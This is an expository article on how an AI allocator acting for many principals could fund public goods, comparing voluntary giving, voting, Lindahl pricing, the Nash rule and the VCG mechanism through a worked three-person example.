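# How an AI serving many principals could fund shared projects nobody owns

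## Why shared projects go unfunded, and what a good funding rule must do

A public good is something that nobody can keep others from using and that everyone can benefit from at once. With street lights, a standard example, a resident who pays for one cannot stop her neighbours from seeing by it, and she has just as much light when they do. Economists call these two properties non-excludability and non-rivalry. Most current definitions require both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Bread has neither property, while a film in a cinema is non-rivalrous but excludable, so the owner can sell tickets.

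Since nobody can charge for the use of a public good, the money for it has to come from taxes, donors or users who choose to give. Economists have proposed many rules for raising and dividing that money. An AI system that acts for many people could in principle run any of these rules, because it can ask people what a project would be worth to them, add up the answers and collect payments. But people change their answers depending on the rule.

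Goodwill can leave even widely used free software without enough maintainers. Ingress NGINX directs incoming web traffic to the right program in Kubernetes, an open-source system that many companies use to run programs across large numbers of machines. In *Ingress NGINX* (2026), Kubernetes' steering and security committees described it as critical infrastructure for about half of cloud native environments and announced that it would get no more fixes after March 2026. Public warnings about a lack of maintainers went back years. According to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025), one or two people had developed it in their evenings and weekends, and even announcing that they planned to wind it down brought in no help. The episode shows a very large group of users leaving the upkeep to a couple of volunteers, though it doesn't prove that the software was worth saving, since replacements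 exist.

That is free riding, which means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that invite it. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, her own contribution probably costs her more than it brings her, and her choice has little effect on theirs. A company that runs Ingress NGINX meets all three, since it would pay an extra maintainer's whole salary while other firms got most of the benefit. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows that his refusal would end the project, but that a thousand cannot, because each will look for a pretext to leave the expense to the rest.

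### One allocator, or an assistant for each person

Suppose the users of such a component, or the residents of a town, let an AI system manage their joint spending. This system, the allocator, collects reports or contributions and decides how much each project gets and who pays. The principals are the people it acts for, whose preferences should count.

A single allocator can serve everybody and hear from each principal directly, or each principal can have a personal assistant whose reports feed into a common rule. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models something close to the first arrangement: backers and objectors commit resources for and against a deployed AI agent, which may act only if the backing reaches a minimum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a working platform of the second kind, though for deliberation rather than money, where AI representatives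 built from people's stated views join group discussions when the people themselves cannot. Personal assistants add another point where information can be distorted. A principal may distort what she tells her assistant, behaviour that *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses, and the assistant may then distort what it reports.

Principals' incentives also depend on whether the allocator may charge them or only divides a pot that someone else has filled. If a principal's bill rises with her reported interest, she gains by understating it. Paul Samuelson, the economist who gave the theory its modern form in 1954, expected people to feign indifference, writing that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in Economic Sociology's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017). When someone else has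 filled the pot, nobody's bill depends on the answers, so each principal has reason to exaggerate the value of her favourite project. In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025) study an allocator that cannot use money and repeatedly decides who gets access to shared goods. They consider it natural for AI agents to multiply every value they report by a common factor, which preserves the proportions between values even though the amounts are wrong.

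### Ana, Ben and Chloe

A small example lets us compare funding rules on the same numbers. Three principals, Ana, Ben and Chloe, would all benefit from one project. If the project receives F dollars in total, each of them gets a benefit worth 2a√F dollars, where a measures how much that person cares about the project: 5 for Ana, 3 for Ben and 2 for Chloe. The square root means early dollars do more good than later ones. At F = 25, Ana's benefit is 50 dollars, and quadrupling the funding to 100 only doubles it.

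How much should the project get? The efficient level is the amount at which the principals' total benefit minus the cost is greatest. To find it, look at one more dollar of funding. It adds a/√F dollars to a principal's benefit (the derivative of 2a√F), and because all three enjoy the same project at once, their gains add up:

5/√F + 3/√F + 2/√F = 10/√F

An extra dollar of funding costs the group one dollar, so the group gains by spending it while 10/√F is above 1 and loses once 10/√F falls below 1. The best funding level is where 10/√F = 1, so F = 100. Total benefit there is 2 × 10 × √100 = 200 dollars, and subtracting the 100 dollars spent leaves a net benefit of 100 dollars.

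The general rule, that the principals' marginal benefits should sum to the marginal cost, is called the Samuelson condition. The benefits are added together because each dollar spent on a public good serves everyone. A loaf of bread, a private good, feeds only one household, so each buyer's own marginal benefit should equal the marginal cost. Samuelson presented his 1954 paper as a mathematical statement of ideas that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had developed over the previous 75 years.

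An allocator with a fixed pot needs a slightly different condition. If it has 50 dollars and two projects, the one above and another whose three values of a add up to 5 instead of 10, it can't afford the efficient levels of 100 and 25 dollars. It does best by splitting the money so that the last dollar brings the same total benefit in each project. That means 40 dollars for the first and 10 for the second, where a further dollar in either would add about 1.58 dollars of total benefit.

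### What voluntary giving yields

Without the allocator, each person gives what she likes. Ana keeps giving until her own gain from another dollar, 5/√F, falls to one dollar, which happens at F = 25. At that point another dollar would bring Ben only 60 cents and Chloe 40 cents, so neither adds anything. A split in which Ben gives 9 dollars, the amount he would choose if he were alone, and Ana gives the remaining 16 is not stable, because Ben would do better to withdraw his gift and let Ana fill the gap. The only stable outcome is that Ana pays all 25 dollars.

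Total benefit is then 100 dollars and net benefit 75. Ana, who pays for everything, ends up with 25 dollars and Chloe with 20, while Ben, who cares less than Ana and pays nothing, ends up with 30. Another dollar would bring the group two dollars of benefit, but nobody has a reason to spend it. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, prove that in general, under private contributions, only the citizen who cares most at the margin influences the level of funding. If all N citizens are alike, giving stops when another dollar would still bring N dollars of total benefit.

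Voluntary giving falls further short of the efficient level in larger groups. If a second Ana, a second Ben and a second Chloe join, the efficient level rises from 100 to 400 dollars, while voluntary giving stays at 25. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* found the same pattern in computer systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort. As identical users join, total voluntary effort stays constant while the efficient amount grows. The exception is a system that is only as reliable as its least careful member. Identical users then voluntarily choose the efficient effort, because anyone who slacks also harms herself. This exception doesn't apply to a common project, where people's payments are added together.

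Shifting small sums between givers doesn't help either. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed under weak assumptions that voluntary giving has a single equilibrium, and that a small redistribution of wealth among contributors leaves the total given unchanged because they adjust their gifts to offset it.

The ability to commit can make things even worse, so quick and reliable assistants may not solve the problem on their own. Suppose Ana's assistant can bind her to a contribution before the other two decide. If it binds her to zero, Ben will pay his 9 dollars. Ana then gets a benefit of 30 dollars for free, whereas she would net only 25 by funding the project herself. So she commits to giving nothing, the project gets 9 dollars instead of 25, and total net benefit drops to 51. Varian shows that moving in sequence never raises total contributions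 in this kind of game and can lower them. A laboratory test, *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009), confirmed the lower total but not the predicted split. Some late movers punished a stingy first mover by giving less than was in their own interest, which pushed first movers to give more.

People give more to shared projects than the model predicts. In a typical public goods experiment, each of ten students gets ten euros and may put any part into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each euro contributed returns only 20 cents to the giver, so a selfish player gives nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that actual contributions are typically between 40% and 60% of the social optimum. They fall when the same group plays repeatedly, though never to zero, and rise when players can talk face to face. The figure of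 25 dollars is therefore a prediction about selfish givers. It is less clear whether it fits AI assistants. An assistant instructed to get its principal the best deal may have none of people's reluctance to free ride.

There is also an old and simple alternative, which is to vote and split the bill equally. With each person paying a third, Ana would like 225 dollars of funding, Ben 81 and Chloe 36, and a majority vote settles on the middle wish. The result is surprisingly good:

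| Outcome | Funding | Ana's net benefit | Ben's | Chloe's | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana commits first, to zero | 9 | 30 | 9 | 12 | 51 |
| Voluntary giving | 25 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 75 |
| Majority vote, equal shares | 81 | 63 | 27 | 9 | 99 |
| Efficient level, equal shares | 100 | 66.67 | 26.67 | 6.67 | 100 |

Voting achieves 99 of a possible 100 here partly by luck. The median voter determines the result of a vote, but the efficient level depends on the average, a point that Buterin and colleagues trace to Howard Bowen in 1943. In this example the median (3) is close to the average (3.33). If a were 6, 2 and 2, the efficient level would still be 100, but the vote would produce 36 and a net benefit of 84. Voting does worst for projects that matter a lot to a few people. Still, the first example shows that a more elaborate rule may improve only slightly on voting.

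### What the dollar figures assume

Ana's benefit is worth 100 dollars if she would give up at most 100 dollars for it. The model assumes that every principal has such a figure for every level of funding, and that a payment lowers her wellbeing dollar for dollar without changing how much she values the project. Economists call these preferences quasi-linear. In practice, the figure may be hard to obtain, especially for something like basic research, and some people value projects for moral reasons that a dollar figure captures poorly.

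Adding up the figures is a further and more contested step, because it treats a dollar of benefit to Chloe as equal to a dollar of benefit to Ana. If Chloe is poor, her low a may reflect a lack of money rather than a lack of need. Buterin and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that society has already distributed basic resources fairly, but no real allocator can rely on that assumption.

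Payments weaken this objection. Ana would accept the move from 25 dollars of funding under voluntary giving to the efficient level of 100 if she paid no more than 75, Ben if he paid no more than 30 and Chloe if she paid no more than 20. Those limits add up to 125, and the project costs 100, so an allocator that can set individual payments can leave all three better off without judging whose dollar matters more. Equal shares would not achieve this, because Ben and Chloe would both be worse off than if they free rode on Ana, as the table shows. An allocator that only divides a pot has no payments to adjust. When it prefers Ana's favourite project to Chloe's, it weighs one person's gain against another's, and the objection applies in full.

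### The tests

Efficiency asks how close a rule gets to F = 100 and a net benefit of 100. It does not settle who should pay.

A rule is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each principal's best choice. In the stronger form, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, honesty is best whatever the others report, so an assistant doesn't need to know anything about them. In the weaker form, Nash incentive compatibility, honesty is guaranteed to be best only when the others play their equilibrium strategies, so an assistant that expects them to behave differently may do better by misreporting. Expectations about others also matter in voluntary giving, where nobody reports anything. Ana's best gift is 25 dollars if the others give nothing, but only 16 if Ben gives 9.

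Budget balance means that the payments collected equal the cost of the projects. If a project costs 100 dollars and the rule collects 80, an outside sponsor must cover the remaining 20. If the rule collects 120, the extra 20 has to go somewhere, and returning it to the principals can spoil the incentives, because they will start adjusting their reports to get a larger refund.

The participation constraint requires that no principal ends up worse off than if the project had not happened. At the efficient level, it caps Ana's payment at 100 dollars, Ben's at 60 and Chloe's at 40. These caps are higher than the ones in the comparison with voluntary giving, so a rule can satisfy the constraint and still leave Ben worse off than under voluntary giving, where Ana pays for everything. The constraint is much harder to meet when someone dislikes the project. The formula 2a√F with a positive a excludes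 that case, but a playground can be a nuisance to the people next door.

Collusion is coordination by some principals that gains them money or influence at the expense of the rest. A rule that no individual can exploit alone can still fail once two of them agree on what to report. One person can do much the same without a partner by running several accounts, which is called a fake-identity or Sybil attack. Buterin and colleagues assume that the funder can verify identities, which is far easier in a town with a register of residents than among anonymous software users.

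No rule can be expected to pass all of these tests in every case. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even in the simpler case of one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation, no mechanism can guarantee efficiency, budget balance and voluntary participation together. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) concludes from this that a designer has to choose which property to relax and how much loss to accept by doing so.

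## Lindahl pricing: each principal pays in proportion to marginal benefit

When Ana, Ben and Chloe split the bill equally, they want very different amounts of funding. The oldest proposal for getting them to agree is to charge them different prices. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that nobody should have to pay for a public activity that brings her no benefit. His student Erik Lindahl turned this into a theory of taxation in 1919. In his theory, each taxpayer pays her own share of the cost of a public service, and the shares are set so that all taxpayers want the same amount of it. A Lindahl price is the price a principal pays per unit of the public good, set equal to that principal's benefit from one more unit. Economists have formalised Lindahl's idea in several ways, and most recent work builds on the definition in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*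 (Foley, 1970).

### Finding the prices

In the running example, a unit of the public good is a dollar of funding. The allocator quotes each principal a price per dollar of funding, with the three prices adding up to one dollar, and asks how much funding she would want if she paid that price for every dollar. At a price p, Ana wants funding to grow until her gain from another dollar, 5/√F, falls to p, so she would ask for 25/p² dollars. Ben would ask for 9/p² at a price p, and Chloe for 4/p². If the answers differ, the allocator raises the price for whoever asked for the most, lowers it for whoever asked for the least, and asks again.

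| Prices for Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana asks for | Ben asks for | Chloe asks for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 225 | 81 | 36 |
| 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 123 | 88 | 76 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three name 100 dollars when their prices are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so the search ends. Ana pays 50 dollars, Ben 30 and Chloe 20. Their benefits are 100, 60 and 40 dollars, so their net benefits are also 50, 30 and 20.

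This outcome is efficient. Each principal stops where her marginal benefit equals her price, and the prices add up to the cost of a dollar of funding, so the marginal benefits do too, which is the Samuelson condition. The budget balances, and nobody is outvoted. Nobody is worse off than with no project, since each principal could have asked for zero and paid nothing. The allocator doesn't need anyone's benefit formula, only how much she wants at a given price, which a personal assistant could answer for her in each round.

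Lindahl pricing depends on each principal answering honestly about how much they want. Ana can lower her price by asking for less than she wants because she is the only buyer at that price, whereas no single buyer in a bread market can move the price.

Even with honest answers, the gains may go to fewer people than expected. Compared with voluntary giving, Lindahl pricing raises the total net benefit by 25 dollars, all of which goes to Ana. Ben and Chloe net the same as they did as free riders. If Ana cared a little more (a = 6 instead of 5), Ben would net 33 dollars under Lindahl pricing but 36 by free riding on her, so he would prefer to have no allocator.

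Each principal's price depends on their benefit from the last dollar of funding, not their total benefit. Suppose a fourth principal, Dan, gets 80 dollars of benefit from the first 25 dollars of funding and nothing from any more. The efficient level is still 100 dollars, and Dan will only agree to it if his price is zero. So he pays nothing, although he gains more from the project than Ben, who pays 30 dollars. Whether that is fair is debatable, but otherwise the principals would not all agree on the amount. A principal harmed by the project would need a negative price, meaning compensation. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) adapts the Lindahl equilibrium to the related case where all the options are harmful.

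### Dividing a fixed pot

Lindahl's idea carries over to an allocator that only divides a pot, provided that it credits each principal with an equal share, which she can spend on projects but cannot keep. Kroer and Peters (2026), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, state Foley's definition for this case. A division of the pot, together with a set of personal prices, is a Lindahl equilibrium if:

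- each principal can afford the whole division with her credit, at her own prices;
- no other division that she could afford would give her more benefit;
- the principals' prices for a project add up to exactly one dollar per dollar of funding if the project gets money, and to at most one dollar if it doesn't.

Suppose ten principals share a pot of 100 dollars, so each has a credit of 10. Six want only project A and four want only project B, and each gets one dollar of benefit for every dollar her project receives. The allocator charges each A supporter a sixth of every dollar that goes to A, charges each B supporter a quarter of every dollar that goes to B, and charges nobody for the project she doesn't want. With her 10 dollars, an A supporter can afford 60 dollars of funding for A, and a B supporter can afford 40 dollars for B. Nobody has a reason to object to the other project's funding,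 because it costs her nothing, so all ten accept the same division of 60 dollars to A and 40 to B.

The 60–40 split produces 520 dollars of benefit, less than the 600 dollars that giving the whole pot to A would produce. Lindahl pricing maximises total benefit when principals spend their own money, as Ana, Ben and Chloe do, but with a pot it gives up some of that benefit so that every principal has equal influence.

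In this example, the allocator could get the same result by giving each principal 10 dollars to donate separately. The results differ if there is a third project, C, that is worth 70 cents per dollar of funding to each of the ten principals. A principal giving separately still puts her 10 dollars into her favourite, because that brings her 10 dollars of benefit and C would bring her only 7. This is free riding, even though the money came from somebody else, and the split is again 60–40. In the Lindahl equilibrium, the whole pot goes to C and everyone pays a tenth of it. Each principal then gets 70 dollars of benefit instead of 60 or 40.

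### The core

The main fairness argument for Lindahl equilibrium is that it always lies in the core. A division of the pot is in the core if no group of principals could take its proportional share of the money and spend it in a way that every member prefers. Giving all 100 dollars to A fails this test, because the four B supporters could take their 40 dollars and fund B. When A and B are the only projects, the only division in the core gives 60 dollars to A and 40 to B.

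The proof goes back to Foley. Suppose some group had a plan that every member prefers and that costs no more than the members' combined credit. No member can afford the plan at her personal prices, since otherwise she would have chosen it already. So the members' combined bill at those prices exceeds their combined credit. But the personal prices of all principals add up to at most one dollar per dollar of funding, so the members' combined bill can't exceed the plan's actual cost, which is no more than their combined credit. This is a contradiction, so no such plan exists.

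How much protection the core gives depends on the setting. In the example with A and B, it leaves no choice. When principals spend their own money, it rules out far fewer outcomes. If Ben and Chloe broke away, they would fund the project with 25 dollars and net 25 dollars between them. They would net 50 dollars under Lindahl prices and about 33 dollars if all three principals split the cost of 100 dollars equally, so they have no reason to leave in either case. The same holds for every other group. We therefore can't use the core to decide whether Lindahl payments are fairer than equal ones. Adding more principals need not settle the question either, since the economist Thomas Muench showed in 1972 that the core of an economy with public goods need not shrink to the Lindahl outcome as the population grows.

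### The Nash rule

The Nash rule also produces the 60–40 split, without using prices. It multiplies all principals' benefits together and picks the division with the largest product. If project A gets x dollars, the product is x⁶(100 − x)⁴. This is zero if either project gets nothing, and it peaks where 6/x = 4/(100 − x), which gives x = 60. Brandon Fain, Ashish Goel and Kamesh Munagala proved in 2016 that the Nash rule and Lindahl pricing give the same division whenever benefits are proportional to funding and every project can absorb any amount of money.

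Because the rule multiplies reported values, an assistant that inflates all its values tenfold raises the product tenfold for every possible division, and the ranking of divisions stays the same. So the uniform exaggeration that Onyeze and colleagues consider natural for AI agents achieves nothing, though other misreports can still work. For the same reason, the rule doesn't account for real differences in need. If the four B supporters needed their project ten times as badly as the others needed theirs, B would still get 40 dollars.

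### Computing the equilibrium

Without funding caps, a simple procedure finds the Nash division. The allocator starts by putting some money in every project. In each round, it divides each principal's share among the projects in proportion to the benefit she got from each in the previous round. If the allocator starts with equal thirds in the example with A, B and C, C's funding rises from 33 dollars to 41, 49 and 57 in the first three rounds and continues towards 100. Thomas Cover described the procedure for investment portfolios in 1984, but for decades nobody knew how fast it converges. Kroer and Peters prove that after t rounds with m projects, the average logarithm of the principals' benefits is within log(m)/t of its maximum. This average is highest exactly where the product of the benefits is highest. They credit Renbo Zhao with finding the same bound independently in 2023.

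Tao and Zheng (2025), in *Fisher Meets Lindahl*, explain why methods from ordinary markets work for public goods. In an ordinary market, everyone faces the same price and chooses their own quantity, while in a Lindahl equilibrium everyone gets the same quantity and faces their own price. Tao and Zheng show that swapping prices and quantities turns any Lindahl equilibrium into the equilibrium of a private-goods market with suitably transformed preferences, so known results carry over. This lets them guarantee that step-by-step price adjustment converges when the allocator divides a pot, which Kroer and Peters had left open. They also extend the match between the Nash rule and Lindahl equilibrium to all concave benefit functions under which doubling the funding of every project doubles the benefit. For other concave functions the two can differ, but a Lindahl equilibrium always reaches at least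 about 69% of the best possible Nash welfare.

When projects have funding caps, as real ones do, the Nash rule can choose a division outside the core. In an example from Kroer and Peters, with the amounts multiplied by ten, Ana, Ben and Chloe share a pot of 60 dollars, 20 each. Ana and Ben both want a joint project that can use at most 30 dollars. Each person also has an uncapped pet project that nobody else cares about. The Nash rule gives 30 dollars to the joint project and 30 to Chloe's pet project. But Ana and Ben are entitled to 40 dollars between them, which would pay for the joint project and put 5 dollars into each of their pet projects. Both would prefer that, so the Nash division is not in the core.

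Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026) explain what goes wrong in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*. The joint project already raises the benefits of two people, so the product grows faster if the next dollar goes to someone else. In effect, the rule penalises Ana and Ben for agreeing with each other. Goel and colleagues propose counting a popular, fully funded project at less than its full value. In this example, counting the joint project at half its value is enough. Ana's and Ben's pet projects then get 5 dollars each, and Chloe's gets 20.

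Fain and his co-authors had asked in 2016 whether any efficient algorithm could find a Lindahl equilibrium with caps, and Kroer and Peters answered yes. Their method searches over contributions instead of over divisions of the pot. Write b for the part of one principal's credit that goes to one project, v for the value she puts on a dollar of funding for it, and x for the project's total funding. The method maximises the sum of

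b · (log v − log(b/x))

over all principals and projects, subject to everyone's credit and to the caps. The first term favours projects that the principal values highly. The second favours spreading a project's cost over its supporters. Kroer and Peters tested the method on real votes about city budgets, and the slowest case, from Warsaw, took 822 seconds of solving time for 14,897 voters and 134 projects. Computing power is therefore no longer a serious obstacle for an allocator with thousands of principals. The answer is always an approximation, because even simple cases can have irrational numbers as their exact solution.

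Caps can also leave money unspent. Suppose two principals have 50 dollars each, and one of them cares only about a project that can use 25. If principals don't have to pay for projects that are worthless to them, 25 dollars stay unspent. Caps can also produce several equilibria, some of which split costs unevenly. Suppose Ana and Ben have 20 dollars each, and there is a joint project that can use 20, plus a pet project for each of them. In one equilibrium, Ana pays for the whole joint project and Ben spends everything on his pet project. That outcome is in the core, even though Ben is free riding. Kroer and Peters' method avoids it and makes them share the cost equally, but the definition of Lindahl equilibrium alone doesn't rule it out.

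### Ranked preferences and indivisible projects

When projects are useless unless fully funded, as a footbridge is, the core can be empty. Suppose six principals share a pot that pays for three projects of equal cost, so any two principals are entitled to one project. The first three principals care only about projects P, Q and R. Their rankings differ: one prefers P to Q to R, the next Q to R to P, and the third R to P to Q. The other three principals have the same pattern of preferences over three different projects. Whatever the allocator picks, one of the two trios gets at most one of its projects. If that project is P, two of the trio's members prefer R and are entitled to buy it. Similarly, two members prefer P to Q, and two prefer Q to R.

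*Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (Song and Nguyen, 2026) adapts the equilibrium to such cases, using only principals' rankings of the possible packages. The classical equilibrium can fail to exist because demand jumps from one package to another when a price changes slightly. Song and Nguyen smooth the jumps by drawing each voter's budget at random, and they require agreement only on the parts of the outcome with a positive price. From this equilibrium they derive a selection that satisfies the core up to a factor of 6.24, down from the previous best of 32. When the list of packages to check is not too long, a computer can efficiently find a selection with a factor of 11.6.

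These factors are still large. In the exact core, at most 10% of voters may prefer a package that costs 10% of the pot. With a factor of 6.24, the limit rises to 62%, and there is no limit for a package that costs more than about 16% of the pot. No method can guarantee a factor below 2 in general. These guarantees are a real advance in theory, but they give little protection to a minority of a third of the voters.

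Much stronger guarantees are possible if principals only mark which projects they approve of and all projects cost the same. Researchers usually study this case as the election of a committee. *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* (2025) rounded a Lindahl equilibrium to whole candidates and got within a factor of 3.65 of the core. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that the core is never empty in this case and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a member of it. The existence proof has been checked in the proof language Lean. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found both the voting rule and the proof in a long session that began with rounding a Lindahl equilibrium.

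The new rule keeps personal payments as a way to prove that a selection of projects is in the core. Every voter gets one unit of credit. She pays only for chosen projects that she approves of, and she keeps a reserve at least as large as her biggest single payment. No chosen project collects more than its price, and the supporters of a rejected project together hold less than its price in reserve. If such payments exist, the selection is in the core, for much the same reason as before, because a group that wanted to switch could not raise the money. This helps anyone who has to trust an allocator, since checking a list of payments takes only additions and comparisons, while deciding directly whether a selection is in the core is intractable in general.

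When projects differ in cost, as most real ones do, the core can be empty even with approval votes, as *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026) notes. Skowron (2026), in *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, extends the new rule to unequal costs and to values between 0 and 1, and proves a slightly weaker guarantee. Under this guarantee, no group can use its share of the pot to make every member better off by 1 or more, the most any single project can be worth to anyone. This is nearly the full core for a principal who cares about twenty small projects, but it offers very little to one who cares about a single large project. *Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (2026) instead uses a lottery, treating a Lindahl equilibrium as a set of probabilities and drawing the selection at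 random. In the structured elections it covers, the lottery satisfies the core exactly before the draw, and every possible selection satisfies it up to one candidate.

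## The VCG mechanism: each principal pays for the effect of their report on others

Under Lindahl pricing, Ana does better if she pretends to care less about the project. If she reports an a of 4 instead of 5, funding falls from 100 dollars to 81 and her bill falls from 50 dollars to 36, which leaves her 4 dollars better off. She gains from the lie because her report sets her price. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, instead charges each principal for the effect of her report on everyone else. The same lie would then leave Ana a dollar worse off.

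Three economists arrived at the idea separately. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey asked how a public marketing agency could get traders to report their supply and demand honestly. He found payments that would do it, but thought they would cost the agency too much. He also suggested a more practical rule for selling a single object by sealed bids, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid then decides whether she wins but not what she pays, so she has no reason to bid anything but her true value.

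Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, found a similar rule for public goods. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, solved a related problem for a company whose head has to rely on what division managers tell him. Suppose each manager receives her own division's profit plus the profit the head expects from all the others, minus a constant. She does best by sending accurate information, and the head doesn't need to know how good her information is.

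*A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) proposed the rule for public decisions in general. Its first example has three voters and two options. One voter would pay 30 dollars to have A instead of B, another would pay 40 dollars for A, and the third would pay 60 dollars for B. A wins by 70 to 60. Without the 30-dollar voter, B would have won by 60 to 40, so she pays the difference of 20 dollars. By the same reasoning, the 40-dollar voter pays 30 dollars. The supporter of B pays nothing because he didn't change the outcome. He could have won by claiming B was worth 100 dollars to him, but then he would have paid 70 dollars for something worth 60.

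### The rule and the proof

With a project that can receive any amount of money, the allocator proceeds as follows:

1. It fixes each principal's default share of the cost before anyone reports. The shares add up to one.
2. It asks each principal how much every level of funding would be worth to her.
3. It chooses the level with the greatest total reported benefit minus cost.
4. For each principal, it works out which level it would have chosen if she had abstained. A principal who abstains still pays her default share of whatever the others choose.
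5. It charges each principal her default share of the chosen level plus a pivotal tax. The tax is the net benefit that the others lose, according to their own reports, because the allocator chose this level and not the one from step 4.

To see why Ana should report honestly, suppose that the others have reported whatever they like, true or false. Write v(F) for Ana's true benefit from F dollars of funding, s for her default share, and H(F) for the others' total reported benefit minus their shares of the cost. Let M be the highest value that H reaches at any level of funding, which is what the others would get if Ana abstained. Her tax is M − H(F), so after paying it and her share she is left with

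v(F) − sF + H(F) − M

Ana's report affects her payment only through the allocator's choice of F, because M depends only on the others' reports and the allocator fixed s in advance. The allocator picks the F that maximises r(F) − sF + H(F), where r(F) is the benefit she reported. If she reports the truth, r equals v and the allocator maximises the quantity she cares about, so no other report can get her a better F.

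The proof holds whether or not the others report honestly, so VCG is incentive-compatible in the stronger, dominant-strategy sense. But the proof covers only a principal who acts alone, and several principals who misreport together can gain.

### The taxes in the example

With equal cost shares and honest reports, the allocator chooses the efficient level of 100 dollars, and each principal owes 33.33 dollars before taxes.

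| Principal | Funding if she or he abstains | What the report does to the others | Pivotal tax | Total payment | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 56.25 | Ben gains 0.42, Chloe loses 4.58 | 4.17 | 37.50 | 62.50 |
| Ben | 110.25 | Ana loses 1.58, Chloe gains 1.42 | 0.17 | 33.50 | 26.50 |
| Chloe | 144 | Ana loses 5.33, Ben gains 2.67 | 2.67 | 36.00 | 4.00 |

If Ana abstained, the allocator would maximise Ben's and Chloe's benefit minus their two thirds of the cost, which is 10√F − (2/3)F. That peaks at F = 56.25, where together they net 37.50 dollars. At F = 100 they net only 33.33 dollars, so Ana pays a tax equal to the difference, 4.17 dollars. Chloe bears all of the harm because she has to help pay for more of a project she cares little about. Ben gains slightly, which lowers Ana's tax a little.

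Ben pays almost nothing because his wishes are close to the group's average, and his report moves funding only from 110.25 dollars to 100. Chloe cares less than Ben but pays a much larger tax, since without her report funding would rise to 144 dollars. The tax depends on how far a report moves the decision, in either direction, not on how much the principal benefits. The taxes total 7 dollars, which the allocator can't simply hand back without disturbing the incentives.

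Suppose Ana again claims that her a is 4. Funding falls to 81 dollars, and her bill (her share plus her tax) falls by 9 dollars, but her benefit falls by 10. If she claims 6, her benefit rises by 10 dollars and her bill by 11, so she loses a dollar either way.

Honest reporting gives Chloe the best result she can get under the rule, but that result can still be worse for her than having no project. If her a were 1, funding would be 81 dollars and she would be 15 dollars worse off than with no project. She should still report honestly, because abstaining would leave her 24 dollars worse off. VCG with equal shares therefore fails the participation constraint when one principal cares much less than the rest.

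The allocator can lower the taxes by choosing better shares, since the proof works with any shares set without using the reports. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, which are the Lindahl prices, funding would stay at 100 dollars if any one principal abstained, so all three taxes would be zero. Tideman and Tullock suggest hiring someone to set the shares and deducting a multiple of the total taxes from that person's pay. The share-setter may use any information about a principal except that principal's earlier reports, since otherwise principals would understate their values now to get lower shares next time. This restriction is awkward for an AI allocator that learns from experience, because it rules out the most useful data.

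### The case for letting software run it

VCG has been famous in economics for decades, but Lalley and Weyl write in *Quadratic Voting* that experience and Vickrey's own warnings suggested his exact scheme was usually impractical. Some of the obstacles look much smaller if software carries it out.

A principal doesn't need a strategy. Vickrey considered this one of the main advantages of his auction, a "saving in mental strain" for bidders who would otherwise have to study the whole market and guess what their rivals would do. A personal assistant is spared the same work, and a more capable assistant has no strategic edge over a simple one that reports accurately.

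The calculations are also much easier to do than they were in 1976. The allocator finds the best level once with everybody included, then again leaving out each principal in turn. Ana, Ben and Chloe need four calculations, each a line of algebra, and a town of ten thousand needs 10,001.

Software may also help with an old problem of motivation. Tideman and Tullock concede that people in a large group have almost no reason to bother to report. Suppose a hundred Anas, a hundred Bens and a hundred Chloes share the cost equally. The efficient level of funding is $1 million, and each Ana nets more than $6,600, but she gains only about $2.80 by reporting instead of abstaining. Few people would describe their preferences in detail for $2.80, but an assistant that already knows those preferences could report them for less than that.

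Clarke expected people with ordinary tastes to let the government estimate their demand, and people with unusual tastes to join groups that reported for them. His rule gives such groups an incentive to report their best estimates. A personal assistant could also report for its principal, without grouping them with others.

In the example, an assistant's small mistakes do little harm. If Ana's assistant wrongly concludes that her a is 4, she loses one dollar out of 62.50. Mistakes cost more when all the assistants make them together. If all three run on the same model and understate everything by 20 percent, funding drops to 64 dollars and the group loses 4 dollars of net benefit. If the same three errors happened one at a time, the losses would total about 1.50 dollars.

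### Getting the values out of people's heads

Ana can report a single number only because the example assumes that everyone's benefit has the form 2a√F. In general, she would have to say what every possible level of funding is worth to her. With several projects that affect each other's value, as a bus line and a car park do, she would need a figure for every combination. If the group can either fund or reject each of twenty projects, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and valuing one per second would take about twelve days without a break. Tideman and Tullock called the data problem "unmanageable". Computers can now store and process that much data easily, but people would still have to provide it.

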